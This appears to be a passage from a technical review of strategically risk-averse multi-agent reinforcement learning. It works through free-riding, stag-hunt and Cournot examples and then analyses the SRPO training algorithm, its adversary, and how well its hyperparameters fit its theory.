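In this game, partners who stay together have a higher joint payoff when one of them free-rides than when both work. Ignoring randomness, a worker and a free-rider average 0.8, while two workers average 0.6. The table includes randomness and also shows a loss when free-riding ends, with the average with the training partner falling from 0.69 to 0.60 and never fully recovering.

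The benefit appears when the partners change. If half the agents always work and half always free-ride, random pairing produces a worker and a free-rider half the time, two workers a quarter of the time, and two free-riders a quarter of the time. The average payoff is

½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0 = 0.55

which is slightly less than the 0.6 that agents would receive if they all worked. (The earlier matrix of four training runs gave strangers a lower average, about 0.47 each, because with so few runs, excluding the training partner noticeably reduces the chance of meeting a complementary one.)

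This advantage of 0.05 depends on c, the cost of working. Two workers receive 1 − c each, while pairing equal numbers of workers and free-riders at random yields an average of ¾ − c/2. Universal work is better only if c is below 0.5. Above that, even strangers do better on average if half of them free-ride, although a quarter of the pairs then get nothing done.

Dividing the work equally also doesn't improve the average result between strangers. If every agent tossed a coin to decide whether to work, nobody would free-ride, but the average would still be 0.55. When partners are drawn at random, the chance that neither works depends only on the population's average amount of work, not on how the agents divide it. An equal division does make the results more predictable. At τ = 0, two free-riders who meet average only 0.27, while two workers average 0.63.

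In the table, strangers gain because caution makes the agents work more. Average effort rises from 54% at τ = 0 to 79% at τ = 10, close to the 80% that maximises strangers' average payoff. Most of this increase comes after the free-riding equilibria disappear, so a designer who stopped raising τ at that threshold would miss more than half of the gain. With unlimited caution, the agents work 95% of the time and waste some of their effort.

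### The same effect with a different kind of caution

Lanzetti and colleagues named the rise in payoffs that robustness often brings *coordination via robustification*. In a game with two actions, their transport distance is the amount of probability that the adversary can move from one action to the other. A player with a distance of 0.2 prepares for a partner who works up to 20 percentage points less often than expected.

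One of their examples has the same payoffs as the work game, and they report that robustness raises both players' payoffs. This result must refer to the equilibrium in which both players mix, because the free-rider in a pure equilibrium already receives the maximum payoff of 1. With distance d, each player works with probability 0.6 + d and receives 0.6 + 0.4d − d². The payoff rises from 0.6 without robustness to a peak of 0.64 when d is 0.2, then returns to 0.6 when d reaches 0.4 and both players always work.

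The equilibria with one worker and one free-rider also remain until d reaches 0.4. A free-rider whose partner always works expects at least 1 − d, which is more than the 0.6 from working as long as d is below 0.4. Players could therefore still end up free-riding over the whole range in which robustness improves the mixed equilibrium. The KL penalty and entropy bonus do better because, at ε = 0.2, they remove the free-riding equilibria at τ = 0.83, and the only equilibrium left improves until τ is about 10.

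The effect also appears in games without a shared reward. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | Employee 0, employer −5 | Employee 10, employer −10 |
| **Work** | Employee 5, employer 0 | Employee 5, employer 5 |

At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses either action half the time, and the employee receives 5 and the employer −2.5. Suppose both adopt a distance of 0.25. The employee prepares for more inspections than the employer carries out, so fewer inspections are enough to deter shirking. The employer prepares for more shirking than occurs, so it stops inspecting only if the employee works more. The employee works 75% of the time and the employer inspects 25% of the time. The employee's payoff rises to about 5.6 and the employer's to about 0.6. Both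 players gain at any distance between 0 and 0.5.

Lanzetti and colleagues also tried a version of the *Braess paradox*, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Two drivers can each take either of two routes. Each journey takes 14 units of time if they choose different routes, and 19 or 20 if they choose the same one. In the worst Nash equilibrium, they choose at random and average 16.7. Adding a bridge between the routes creates a shortcut that is fast when one driver uses it but takes 22 units when both do. In the worst equilibrium with the bridge, each driver takes the shortcut a tenth of the time, and the average rises to 17. With a distance of just 0.1, both drivers avoid the shortcut because they worry about meeting each other there, and the average returns to 16.7.

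The last example is *Cournot competition*, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In a simulation with four firms and three markets, robust firms prepared for their rivals to overproduce by cutting their own output, and all of them earned more.

Lanzetti and colleagues show that when two firms compete in a market, robustness acts like an increase in each firm's production cost. Suppose the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 minus the firms' total output. Two ordinary firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If each firm plans for its rival to make 3 more units than expected, both make 3 units and earn 18, as they would in a cartel. This cooperation harms their customers, who get fewer goods and pay 2 more for each one.

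In both the two-robot game and Cournot competition, the players' actions are substitutes, so preparing for a harmful partner leads a player to do what benefits its actual partner. Each robot does more work in case the other does less, and the extra work helps the other robot. Cournot firms help each other by producing less, which each does in case the other produces more.

Economists studied this principle long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* (2002), Eichberger and Kelsey examined the effect of *ambiguity*, uncertainty to which players cannot assign definite probabilities, in symmetric games where the players' combined actions help or harm everyone. Ambiguity moved the equilibrium in opposite directions depending on whether the actions were substitutes or complements, and these directions reversed if the actions were harmful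 instead of helpful. They also applied their analysis to voluntary donations to a public good and showed that ambiguity may reduce free-riding.

*Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?* (Bramoullé and Treich, 2009) models polluters who share a resource and do not know how much damage their emissions will cause. They always emit less than they would if they knew the damage, and if they are risk-averse, this can leave them better off. As with the two robots, caution offsets each player's tendency to ignore its effect on the others. However, the polluters are cautious about the size of the damage, while strategically risk-averse agents are cautious about what other players will do.

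People may not respond to each of these fears in the same way. In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025), 83 pairs of people drew on a common resource over several rounds. Uncertainty about the environment predicted how much they took, but uncertainty about the other player did not.

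## Games in which caution destroys cooperation

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does. The table shows the first hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
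| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 2 | 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose Stag, and also for both to choose Hare. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons for preferring one equilibrium to another. Mutual Stag is *payoff-dominant* because it pays both players more. In a symmetric game with two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Here the two actions tie, because each averages 2 against such a partner. If a hare were worth 2.1, Hare would be risk-dominant and mutual Stag would still be payoff-dominant. Hare is the security strategy because it guarantees at least 2, while Stag can pay less.

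Hunting stag is worth more when the partner does it too, so the hunters' efforts are complements. Theorem 4.5, on free-riding, still applies to this game. The table's payoffs equal a shared reward of 6 if both hunt stag and 2 otherwise, minus a private cost of 2 for hunting stag. If both hunters choose Hare, they satisfy the theorem because both have zero private cost, but their shared reward is 2 instead of 6.

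### How sure of the partner a hunter must be

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. A risk-neutral hunter compares 4q with 2 and chooses Stag if q is above 0.5. Under the entropic risk measure, Stag is worth −(1/τ) log(q exp(−4τ) + 1 − q), and this is more than 2 when

q > 1/(1 + exp(−2τ))

The required confidence rises to 0.73 at τ = 0.5 and 0.88 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, the adversary reduces how often a partner hunts stag from 88% of the time to 12%.

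A cautious hunter can also mix the two actions. Choosing Stag with probability x earns 2 + 2x if the partner hunts stag and 2 − 2x if not. The best x is log(q/(1 − q))/(4τ), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. So a hunter whose confidence q is above 0.5 chooses Stag at least sometimes, but always choosing it requires more confidence than the formula above gives.

The last column of the table gives a tipping point for two hunters with the same τ who repeatedly adjust to each other's latest strategy. They end up always hunting stag if they start above it and always hunting hare if they start below it.

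| τ | Pure Stag beats pure Hare above | Always Stag is the best reply above | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At τ = 0.5, for example, two hunters who both start at 80% Stag move to 69%, then 41%, then zero. Two risk-neutral hunters with the same start go straight to 100%.

Mutual Stag remains an equilibrium at every τ if the partner is certain to hunt stag, because a KL adversary cannot add an action that the partner never takes. The entropy bonus removes this certainty by making each player occasionally choose Hare. A partner's rare mistakes then discourage hunting stag, just as they discourage free-riding. With ε = 0.2, mutual Stag disappears once τ exceeds about 1.5, and both players then hunt hare almost all the time. Just before this happens, each player chooses Hare only about once in 7,700 hunts.

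Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by four puts them on the same 0-to-1 scale as the work game's, and ε stays at 0.2. Without caution, the players in the better equilibrium hunt stag 86% of the time and receive an average payoff of 0.80. That equilibrium disappears when τ reaches about 0.21. In the remaining equilibrium, they hunt stag 14% of the time and average 0.45. Free-riding in the work game lasts until τ reaches about 0.83, so at this ε, any τ high enough to end it also eliminates the better equilibrium in the stag hunt.

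### Caution about payoffs and caution about updates

The calculation so far takes the partner's behaviour as given, but when both players are learning, each one's experiments also disturb the other. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study how this makes agents abandon cooperation they have already learned in a stag hunt.

In the main example, the payoff is 5 for mutual Stag, 2 for Hare and −5 for hunting stag alone. A risk-neutral agent does better hunting stag only if its partner does so more than 70% of the time. If the partner tries Hare more than 30% of the time, the agent learns to hunt stag less often. This gives the partner less reason to hunt stag, and the two gradually settle into mutual Hare.

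Ganguly and colleagues show that aversion to risky payoffs makes this worse. They use the *entropic value at risk*, which is the worst expected payoff over all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the real one. (The adversary in the objective of Qu and colleagues can go further, but pays for it.) They approximate this measure by the average payoff minus β standard deviations. Hare has a standard deviation of zero, so only Stag loses value, and the threshold p\* rises to about

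p\* + β√(p\*(1 − p\*))

The paper's formula divides the last term by the payoff spread, which is 10 in this example, but the spread multiplies every term in the equation that defines the threshold, so it cancels. Without that division, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.75 when β = 0.1, whereas the paper's formula gives 0.705. The approximation treats payoffs as normally distributed, which is crude for an action with only two possible payoffs, but the threshold moves in the same direction as in the exact calculation for the entropic risk measure above.

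Their remedy leaves the payoffs alone and makes the agent learn more slowly from an unpredictable partner. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often its partner hunts stag. After each round in which the agent itself chose Stag, it multiplies its policy update by

1/(1 + βp̂(1 − p̂))

At β = 1, the update is a fifth smaller when the partner is equally likely to choose either action than when the partner is completely predictable, in which case it is unchanged. The update from playing Hare is not reduced, because Hare's payoff does not depend on the partner.

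Damping helps agents keep hunting stag once they are succeeding at it, but makes it harder for them to start. Ganguly and colleagues claim that it lowers the threshold in any symmetric coordination game, but the condition in their proof sketch implies something narrower. A policy-gradient learner compares each reward with a baseline, usually its recent average. If the agent has been averaging 5 because both players were hunting stag, Stag results below 5 count against Stag. Damping makes them count less, so at β = 1 the threshold falls from 0.70 to about 0.63. If the agent has been averaging 0, Stag results above 0 count in Stag's favour. Damping makes these count less too, so the threshold rises to about 0.74.

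In the experiments, agents trained with PPO for 3,000 episodes beside a partner whose strategy changed randomly at every step. With extra noise in the partner's strategy, the results were:

| Agent | How often it hunted stag | Joint payoff, as a multiple of the payoff if it always hunted hare |
|---|---|---|
| Damped updates (β = 1) | over 92% | 2.88 |
| Ordinary PPO | about 75% | 2.51 |
| Amplified updates (β = −1) | about 10% | 1.27 |

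The payoffs are for the stronger of two noise levels. They are weak evidence about caution towards payoffs, because the three agents differ only in how strongly they learn from Stag. The labels are also inconsistent. Ganguly and colleagues describe positive β as the risk-sensitive setting when they define the method, but here they call the agent with β = 1 risk-seeking. The relevant evidence on their claim about caution comes from a further experiment, in which positive β again denotes risk aversion. When the partner's noise reached 40%, Stag play fell to about 50% among the more risk-averse agents but stayed above 90% among risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents.

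A high rate of Stag is also a doubtful measure of success with such a partner. If the random changes favour neither action, the partner hunts stag half the time. At payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, an agent that always hunts stag with this partner averages 0, whereas always hunting hare would earn it 2. The theory also covers only repeated games with two actions and no changing state, so it does not show what damping would do in a longer task.

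### How learning can favour the safe action

Agents may miss the best equilibrium even when they share every reward and penalty. Suppose two robots in a warehouse can lift a crate together, push it together, or sweep the floor. Lifting is the best way to move the crate, but the crate breaks if one robot lifts while the other pushes. Both robots receive the same reward, shown in the table.

| | Partner lifts | Partner pushes | Partner sweeps |
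|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| **Push** | −20 | 4 | 1 |
| **Sweep** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the start of training, the partner chooses more or less at random. Against a random partner, lifting averages −3, pushing −5 and sweeping 1.3. Each robot therefore learns to sweep, which makes sweeping an even better reply for the other. Lifting becomes worthwhile only when the partner lifts at least 55% of the time, assuming it divides the rest equally between pushing and sweeping. Neither robot reaches that point, so they keep sweeping and get 2 instead of the 10 they would get by lifting together.

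Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a drift towards a robust but inferior joint policy, caused by the noise that each agent's exploration adds to the other's learning. Agents can drift this way even with no aversion to risk, but caution strengthens the drift because it gives the most weight to the broken crate.

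The traditional remedy is to make learners forgiving. In *hysteretic* Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value quickly when a result is better than expected but lowers it slowly when a result is worse. *Lenient* learning goes further and ignores some of the worse results completely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which each action in each situation has a temperature, T, which starts high and shrinks by a fixed proportion with every update. After a worse result than expected, the agent lowers its estimate with probability exp(−KT), where K is a constant. With K = 1, this probability is 14% when T is 2 and 90% when T has fallen to 0.1. The agent therefore tends to ignore early failures, when its partner is still experimenting, and to learn from later ones.

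Leniency causes problems when rewards are random, because the agent cannot tell whether a bad result came from its partner or from bad luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how a lenient agent may favour an action that looks good only because of a few lucky rewards, while an agent that averages all its rewards may fall into relative overgeneralisation.

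### Optimism as the reverse of caution

These methods began as rules of thumb. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from the same mathematics as strategic risk aversion. The adversary becomes a benevolent helper, who changes behaviour to increase the reward and pays a KL penalty for doing so. For a single move, an action is worth

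maximum over p of [ U(x, p) − KL(p, q)/β ] = (1/β) log Σ q_j exp(βu_j)

Here β is the degree of optimism and has no connection with the β of Ganguly and colleagues. The formula is the entropic risk measure with the sign of τ reversed. Applied to the two robots, with a partner who chooses at random, it changes the ranking of the actions:

| Action | Cautious value (τ = 0.1) | Average | Optimistic value (β = 0.1) |
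|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | −10.6 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| Push | −10.9 | −5.0 | −0.9 |
| Sweep | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The value of sweeping hardly changes, because it depends little on the partner. An optimistic robot tries lifting, and if its partner is equally optimistic, both soon learn that lifting together gives a reward of 10.

In a task with many steps, the helper changes the behaviour of all the agents together, including the learner. Zhang and colleagues would have preferred a separate helper for each agent, but found this generally intractable. Optimism affects which equilibrium the agents reach, but they prove that it does not create or remove equilibria among deterministic policies. If every agent's action is certain, the helper cannot change anything, just as an adversary cannot undermine a partner who is certain to hunt stag.

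The first test was a small grid in which two agents each move between four positions. The best outcome requires both to stand at position 2, but if one of them slips to a neighbouring position, they lose 10. Standing together at position 4 earns less but is safer. Risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at position 4, while optimistic agents spent most of theirs at position 2. The agents' values were calculated exactly, so the test shows the effect of the objective without estimation error.

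In the second test, two agents each controlled part of a table and had to learn from samples to keep a ball in its centre. Over ten training runs, the most optimistic agents averaged 169.2, hysteretic agents 167.9 and ordinary Q-learners 167.1. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but the difference between the most optimistic agents and ordinary Q-learners is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The optimistic agents' scores did vary less from run to run. The derivation of the learning rule assumes an environment without randomness, so it does not solve the problem of lucky rewards.

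*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that estimate the whole distribution of rewards an action might bring. An optimistic agent judges each action by only the top quarter of that distribution. In a game with a single move, the action needed for the highest reward, 8, had an average value of −56, against −26 for the safest action. Agents that explored by occasionally choosing at random settled for 5, while optimistic ones reached 8 more often. But Oh and colleagues warn that permanent optimism fails in long episodes, where agents eventually have to act on realistic estimates, so they start with the top quarter and gradually widen the range to the full distribution.

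### Why pessimism raises effort in one game and lowers it in another

Caution raises effort in games with strategic substitutes and lowers it in games with strategic complements. One body of theory supports caution for cooperative agents and another supports the opposite, but they are compatible because they concern these different games.

Two small games show the difference. Take the two robots from the previous section that share a target, where each robot's best effort is half of whatever its partner leaves undone. If both expect their partner to supply d less than it really does, each robot's effort satisfies

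a = (ā − (a − d))/2, which gives a = (ā + d)/3

Pessimism raises each effort by d/3. Now consider a game in which each player's best effort is a fixed amount h plus half of the partner's effort:

a = h + (a − d)/2, which gives a = 2h − d

The same pessimism lowers each effort by the full d. The effects also differ in size. With substitutes, one robot's extra effort leaves less for the other to do, which partly cancels the initial increase. With complements, each player's cut leads the other to cut further. A designer who does not know which kind of game the agents will play therefore risks losing more from caution than it could gain, at least when players respond to each other equally strongly in both games.

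Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, prove the general result for games where a player cares only about a combined measure of the others' actions, and benefits when it rises. Under complements, greater pessimism cannot raise the highest or the lowest equilibrium. Under substitutes, their result is confined to symmetric equilibria of symmetric games, where greater pessimism raises effort. (The abstract of their 2002 paper gives the two directions the other way round, but the 2006 theorems and their proofs leave no doubt.)

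They also show that, with enough distrust, pessimists are left with only the worse equilibrium and optimists with only the better one. In the simplest version of their model, a player gives weight δα to the worst outcome, δ(1 − α) to the best, and the remaining 1 − δ to the payoff it expects. Here δ measures how much the player distrusts its own beliefs, and α measures its pessimism. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 2 and 0, a player who believes that the partner will hunt stag values Stag at 4(1 − δα). This is less than 2 if δα is above one half, so mutual Stag is no longer an equilibrium. If δ(1 − α) is above one half, a player chooses Stag even when it believes that the partner will hunt hare, so mutual Hare is no longer an equilibrium.

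Unlike a KL adversary, this player can doubt even a partner it believes is certain to hunt stag. The doubt can also spread among players. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) considers players who decide whether to invest after receiving imprecise private signals about how good the investment is. Each is unsure about the signals, and therefore about what the others will do, and knows the others have the same doubts. As a result, in one example, the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

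Under Theorem 4.1, caution raises the shared reward. The theorem excludes games in which caution destroys cooperation because it assumes a parabolic reward, which makes the players' efforts substitutes. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that caution lowers performance in some games that lack the required structure.

### Finding cooperation and keeping it with a stranger

Whether caution helps with a new partner also depends on how often agents would have learned to cooperate without it. Suppose a share s of separate training runs ends in mutual Stag and the rest in mutual Hare. An agent gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 if it hunts stag alone, and 2 if it hunts hare, whatever its partner does. Agents then average 2 + 2s with the partners they trained with. When agents from different runs meet, a stag hunter gets 4 only if its partner also hunts stag, so the average is 4s² + 2(1 − s).

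| Runs that end in mutual Stag | Average with training partner | Average with stranger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| All | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If caution leads every training run to Hare, the agents average a payoff of 2 with any partner. For agents paired with strangers, this is a small improvement if fewer than half the runs would otherwise have found Stag, and a loss if more than half would have. The loss is largest when all of them would have.

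The results on optimism concern the first step, finding cooperation. Zhang and colleagues tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. If optimism makes more runs reach Stag, agents from different runs should also benefit when paired, but this is an inference from the table that their experiments did not test. Ganguly and colleagues study how to maintain cooperation during training while a partner's behaviour fluctuates. Their agents keep learning throughout, so the results do not show how a finished policy would perform with a stranger.

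No training objective can remove the tradeoff a finished policy faces between strangers who hunt stag and strangers who hunt hare. An agent that hunts stag with probability x gets 2 + 2x with a stranger who hunts stag and 2 − 2x with one who hunts hare, so raising x gains as much with the first as it loses with the second. Training for caution or optimism only changes x, and the best x depends on what share of the strangers hunt stag.

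## How the objective becomes a training algorithm

In the work game and the stag hunt, a short formula gives the adversary's best choice: multiply the probability of each partner action by exp(−τ × payoff) and rescale. The payoffs come straight from a table. In a task with many steps there is no such table, because the worth of an action depends on what both players do afterwards. The adversary then has to plan for every later situation as well. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the agent's risk-adjusted value in situation s becomes

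V(s) = −(1/τ) log Σ q(b|s) exp(−τu(s, b))

Here q(b|s) is the probability that the real partner takes action b in situation s, the sum is over all the partner's actions, and u(s, b) is the agent's expected immediate reward plus γ times V in the next situation.

If there are only a few hundred situations, a computer can calculate V for each one. Tasks such as steering by camera or holding a conversation have far too many situations for this, so people use neural networks. The adversary must then be a neural network too, and finding the worst one means training it to completion. Qu and colleagues point out that even evaluating the objective requires solving a large non-convex optimisation problem, in which a search can get stuck at a poor solution. The solution also goes out of date as soon as the agent changes. In Overcooked, each agent trains for about two million interactions with the environment.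 If finding the worst partner took as many, repeating this for each of 200 updates would take 400 million.

### An adversary that learns alongside the agent

SRPO gives each agent its own adversary, so two agents need four policies. The adversary is a neural network that takes the teammate's place and improves a little whenever the agent does, without ever solving its own problem completely. Mazumdar and colleagues introduced these extra players to prove theorems about equilibria, and SRPO trains them. Qu and colleagues build SRPO on PPO, but the same approach would work with other policy optimisation methods.

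Let θ₁ stand for the weights of the first agent's network, θ₂ for its teammate's and φ₁ for its adversary's. One iteration for the first agent goes as follows:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with the adversary. The real teammate takes no part.
2. A critic, which is another network that predicts the reward still to come, helps to estimate the *advantage* of each step: how much better things turned out than expected.
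3. The agent takes a PPO step towards the actions that turned out well, with the usual clipping and entropy bonus.
4. The adversary takes a step towards the actions that turned out badly for the agent, and pays a penalty for departing from the teammate's current policy.
5. The critic adjusts its predictions to reduce their squared error.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat several times on the same batch. The teammate goes through the same iteration with its own adversary, which incurs a penalty for departing from the first agent's policy.

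The agent maximises

average over t of [ min(w_t A_t, clip(w_t) A_t) + ε × entropy of the agent's policy ]

and the adversary maximises

average over t of [ min(−v_t A_t, −clip(v_t) A_t) − (1/τ) KL(π_φ₁, π_θ₂) ]

The term A_t is the agent's estimated advantage at step t. The ratio w_t is the probability of the agent's action under its updated policy, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the batch. The ratio v_t is the same ratio for the adversary. The function clip(·) limits a ratio to the range from 1 − κ to 1 + κ, where κ is often 0.2. The KL term compares the adversary's policy, π_φ₁, with the teammate's, π_θ₂, in the situations in the batch. The symbols τ and ε are defined as before.

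The second formula differs slightly from the one in the paper's main text, which puts a minus sign in front of the agent's whole clipped term. Taken literally, the main-text formula uses the agent's ratio instead of the adversary's. Its minus sign also turns the minimum into a maximum, which removes the limit on the changes that clipping should restrain. The derivation in the appendix uses the adversary's own ratio and then follows PPO, which gives the version above. Another passage in the appendix swaps the roles, so that the agent minimises and the adversary maximises, but the pseudocode has them right. Running code would settle these details, and according to the second version of the paper, dated 2 March 2026, it will be released on publication.

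### How the absent teammate still matters

The agent never plays with its teammate during training, but the teammate influences it through the KL penalty. In the work game, suppose the teammate works 90% of the time, the adversary currently works 70% of the time, and the agent works 50% of the time. Against this adversary, working earns the agent 0.6 and idling earns 0.7, so its next update moves it towards idling. With κ = 0.2, the agent gains nothing in this iteration from raising its probability of idling above 60%.

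The adversary weighs the harm it can do against the penalty. The agent averages 0.8 when the adversary works and 0.3 when it idles, so each percentage point that the adversary moves from working to idling lowers the agent's average by 0.005. The same move raises the KL divergence by about 0.0135, which is multiplied by 1/τ to give the added penalty. At τ = 2, the added penalty is about 0.0068, which is more than the harm, so the adversary moves back towards the teammate's behaviour. If the agent did not change, the adversary would settle at working 77% of the time. At τ = 10, the added penalty is only 0.0014, and the adversary would keep shifting towards idling until it worked 6% of the time. Working would then be much better for the agent than idling, and later iterations would move the agent towards it.

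The next table repeats the calculation for a less reliable teammate. The agent still works half the time.

| Teammate works | Adversary settles at (τ = 2) | Adversary settles at (τ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 6% |
| 50% | 27% | 1% |

At τ = 2, the agent's better choice between working and idling depends on the teammate's habits, but at τ = 10 the agent should work in either case. A high τ therefore makes training depend less on the particular teammate, so strategies from separate runs become more alike.

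As τ approaches 0, the adversary must copy the teammate exactly, and the agent's objective becomes that of ordinary IPPO, so Qu and colleagues treat IPPO as the case τ = 0. In practice the match would only be approximate, because the teammate keeps changing and the adversary will lag behind as it learns to copy it.

At the other extreme, the adversary is unconstrained and training becomes ordinary adversarial training, which Qu and colleagues note is often unstable and makes agents too cautious. They credit the KL penalty with stabilising SRPO, since it keeps the adversary close to a partner that is trying to do the task. But the penalty is only as informative as the teammate's policy, and the adversary can lead the agent into situations the teammate never encountered in training, where the teammate's network may output almost any action.

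### What the extra players cost

Qu and colleagues gave SRPO and IPPO the same number of interactions with the environment and report that the two took roughly the same time to train in every task. They give no timings, but the pseudocode makes the claim plausible. Both algorithms train two policies on each batch of two-player episodes (the two agents in IPPO, one agent and its adversary in SRPO). SRPO's only extra work is computing the teammate's action probabilities for the KL penalty.

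If the interaction total counts every batch, each SRPO agent learns from half as many episodes as an IPPO agent, so the comparison is, if anything, unfavourable to SRPO. SRPO may also not reach a given level of skill as fast as IPPO, even though both take the same time to train on the same number of interactions. SRPO also has to store twice as many policies, which matters little for the small networks used in Hanabi (two layers of 128 or 256 units) but much more for large language models.

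The method as written becomes unwieldy for larger teams because each of n agents needs an adversary that controls the other n − 1 players, and each agent learns from only one batch in n. In four-player Hanabi, Qu and colleagues instead train one adversary and one policy that all players share, and assign the adversarial role at random in each rollout. The number of networks then does not depend on team size.

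This shortcut also changes the objective. In the formal objective, the adversary controls all three of an agent's teammates and can coordinate their behaviour. The description suggests that the shortcut makes only one player adversarial at a time, so that each of the others has one hostile teammate and two ordinary ones. An agent trained this way would face a weaker adversary and get no practice with two or three unreliable teammates at once.

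### Where the implementation departs from the theory

The strongest convergence results for risk-averse agents depend on strong monotonicity, a property that leads players in small games to a single equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar show that, in a single-move game with this property, each simple gradient step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, provided that each player's step size is scaled correctly. SRPO likewise lets agents and adversaries learn at different rates. But training a neural network adjusts its weights, not its action probabilities, and the relation between the two is too irregular to preserve strong monotonicity.

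Zhang and Mazumdar's convergence proof covers only games with finitely many states, but they also adapt the method to neural networks with a replay buffer (a store of past experience) and test it in an inspection game, a cooperative grid world and a game of tag. They report more stable learning than with risk-neutral methods. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends the theory to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which are still far simpler than a neural network.

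SRPO also differs from the method that Zhang and Mazumdar analyse, in which the policy learns faster than the critic. In Hanabi, Qu and colleagues set the learning rate at 0.0007 for the policy and 0.001 for the critic. Learning rates for different networks are not strictly comparable, but these do not suggest the fast policy and slow critic that the proof requires.

A less obvious departure concerns the KL penalty. Qu and colleagues leave it out of the agent's formula, arguing that it does not depend on the agent's weights. This is correct in a game with one move, but over many steps the agent's actions affect which situations arise, and therefore how large the adversary's later penalties are. The values defined in the appendix include these future penalties, but the pseudocode stores only the rewards and never adds the penalties to them.

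The omission can change what the agent learns. Suppose it must first choose between a certain reward of 0.65 and a task that gives a reward of 1 if the partner does its share, as the real partner does 90% of the time. At τ = 2, the task's risk-adjusted value is 0.75, the sum of an expected reward of 0.55 against the adversary and the adversary's penalty of 0.20. The agent should therefore choose the task under the theoretical objective. An agent that counts only rewards compares 0.55 with 0.65 and takes the certain reward. If the code follows the pseudocode here, SRPO agents avoid some situations that they would enter under the intended objective.

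The learned adversary may instead be too mild. It only discovers harmful actions by trying them, clipping limits how much its policy can change in each iteration, and its target shifts as the agent learns. The agent's value against such an adversary is higher than V, because V is the minimum over all possible adversaries. The lower bound on the payoff with a new partner is V minus a penalty for how much that partner differs from the old one, so a bound calculated from this higher value would be too high.

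For a free-rider at τ = 2 whose partner worked 90% of the time in training, a perfect adversary would work 55% of the time, giving a V of 0.75. If the learned adversary still works 80% of the time, the free-rider's value against it, including the adversary's penalty, is 0.82. Using 0.82 in place of V would imply that the free-rider earns at least 0.57 with a new partner who works half the time, when it actually earns 0.50. An evaluator could check for this error by freezing the agent and training the adversary further, or by training several new ones, to see whether the agent's value falls. The result would still be an estimate of V, not a guarantee.

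### Choosing the degree of caution

Qu and colleagues set τ separately for each task. Their tasks are Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, a version of Overcooked in which two agents carry onions to a pot, a game of Tag in which two chasers pursue a runner, and a debate in which two language models work on the same maths problem. The last column of the table shows the penalty, log(20)/τ, that an adversary incurs at a single step for taking with certainty an action that the teammate takes 5% of the time.

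| Task | τ | ε | τε | Penalty for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Tag | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Language-model debate | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hanabi | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 300 |

In Overcooked, delivering an onion earns 10, so a penalty of 0.3 would do little to deter an adversary from preventing a delivery. In this version of Hanabi, the highest possible score is 9, so an adversary would never accept a penalty of 300. Even if an action lost the team all nine points, the best adversary would raise the odds of choosing it over a harmless action by only about 9%. SRPO with these settings should therefore be very close to IPPO in Hanabi. If it behaves differently, part of the reason may be that the adversary copies the other players imperfectly, which gives the agent some practice with a slightly unfamiliar partner.

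Even if the theorem on easily computed equilibria covered SRPO's pairing of KL divergence with entropy, only the Overcooked settings would meet its condition on τε (at least 1 for two players and 3 for four). The debate has no entropy bonus, so the theorem that enough caution removes free-riding doesn't cover it either. But a language model still gives every possible word some probability, so the adversary can make other words more likely.

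No single value of τ suits all tasks, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, τ has to be ten times smaller to produce the same adversary. PPO code often rescales the advantages to a standard spread, in which case τ's effect depends on that spread instead. The theory is little help in choosing τ, because its bound for removing free-riding was hundreds of times too high even in the work game. A designer has to try several values and compare the agents in cross-play, which multiplies the training compute by the number of values tried.

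## Cross-play experiments in simulated games and with language models

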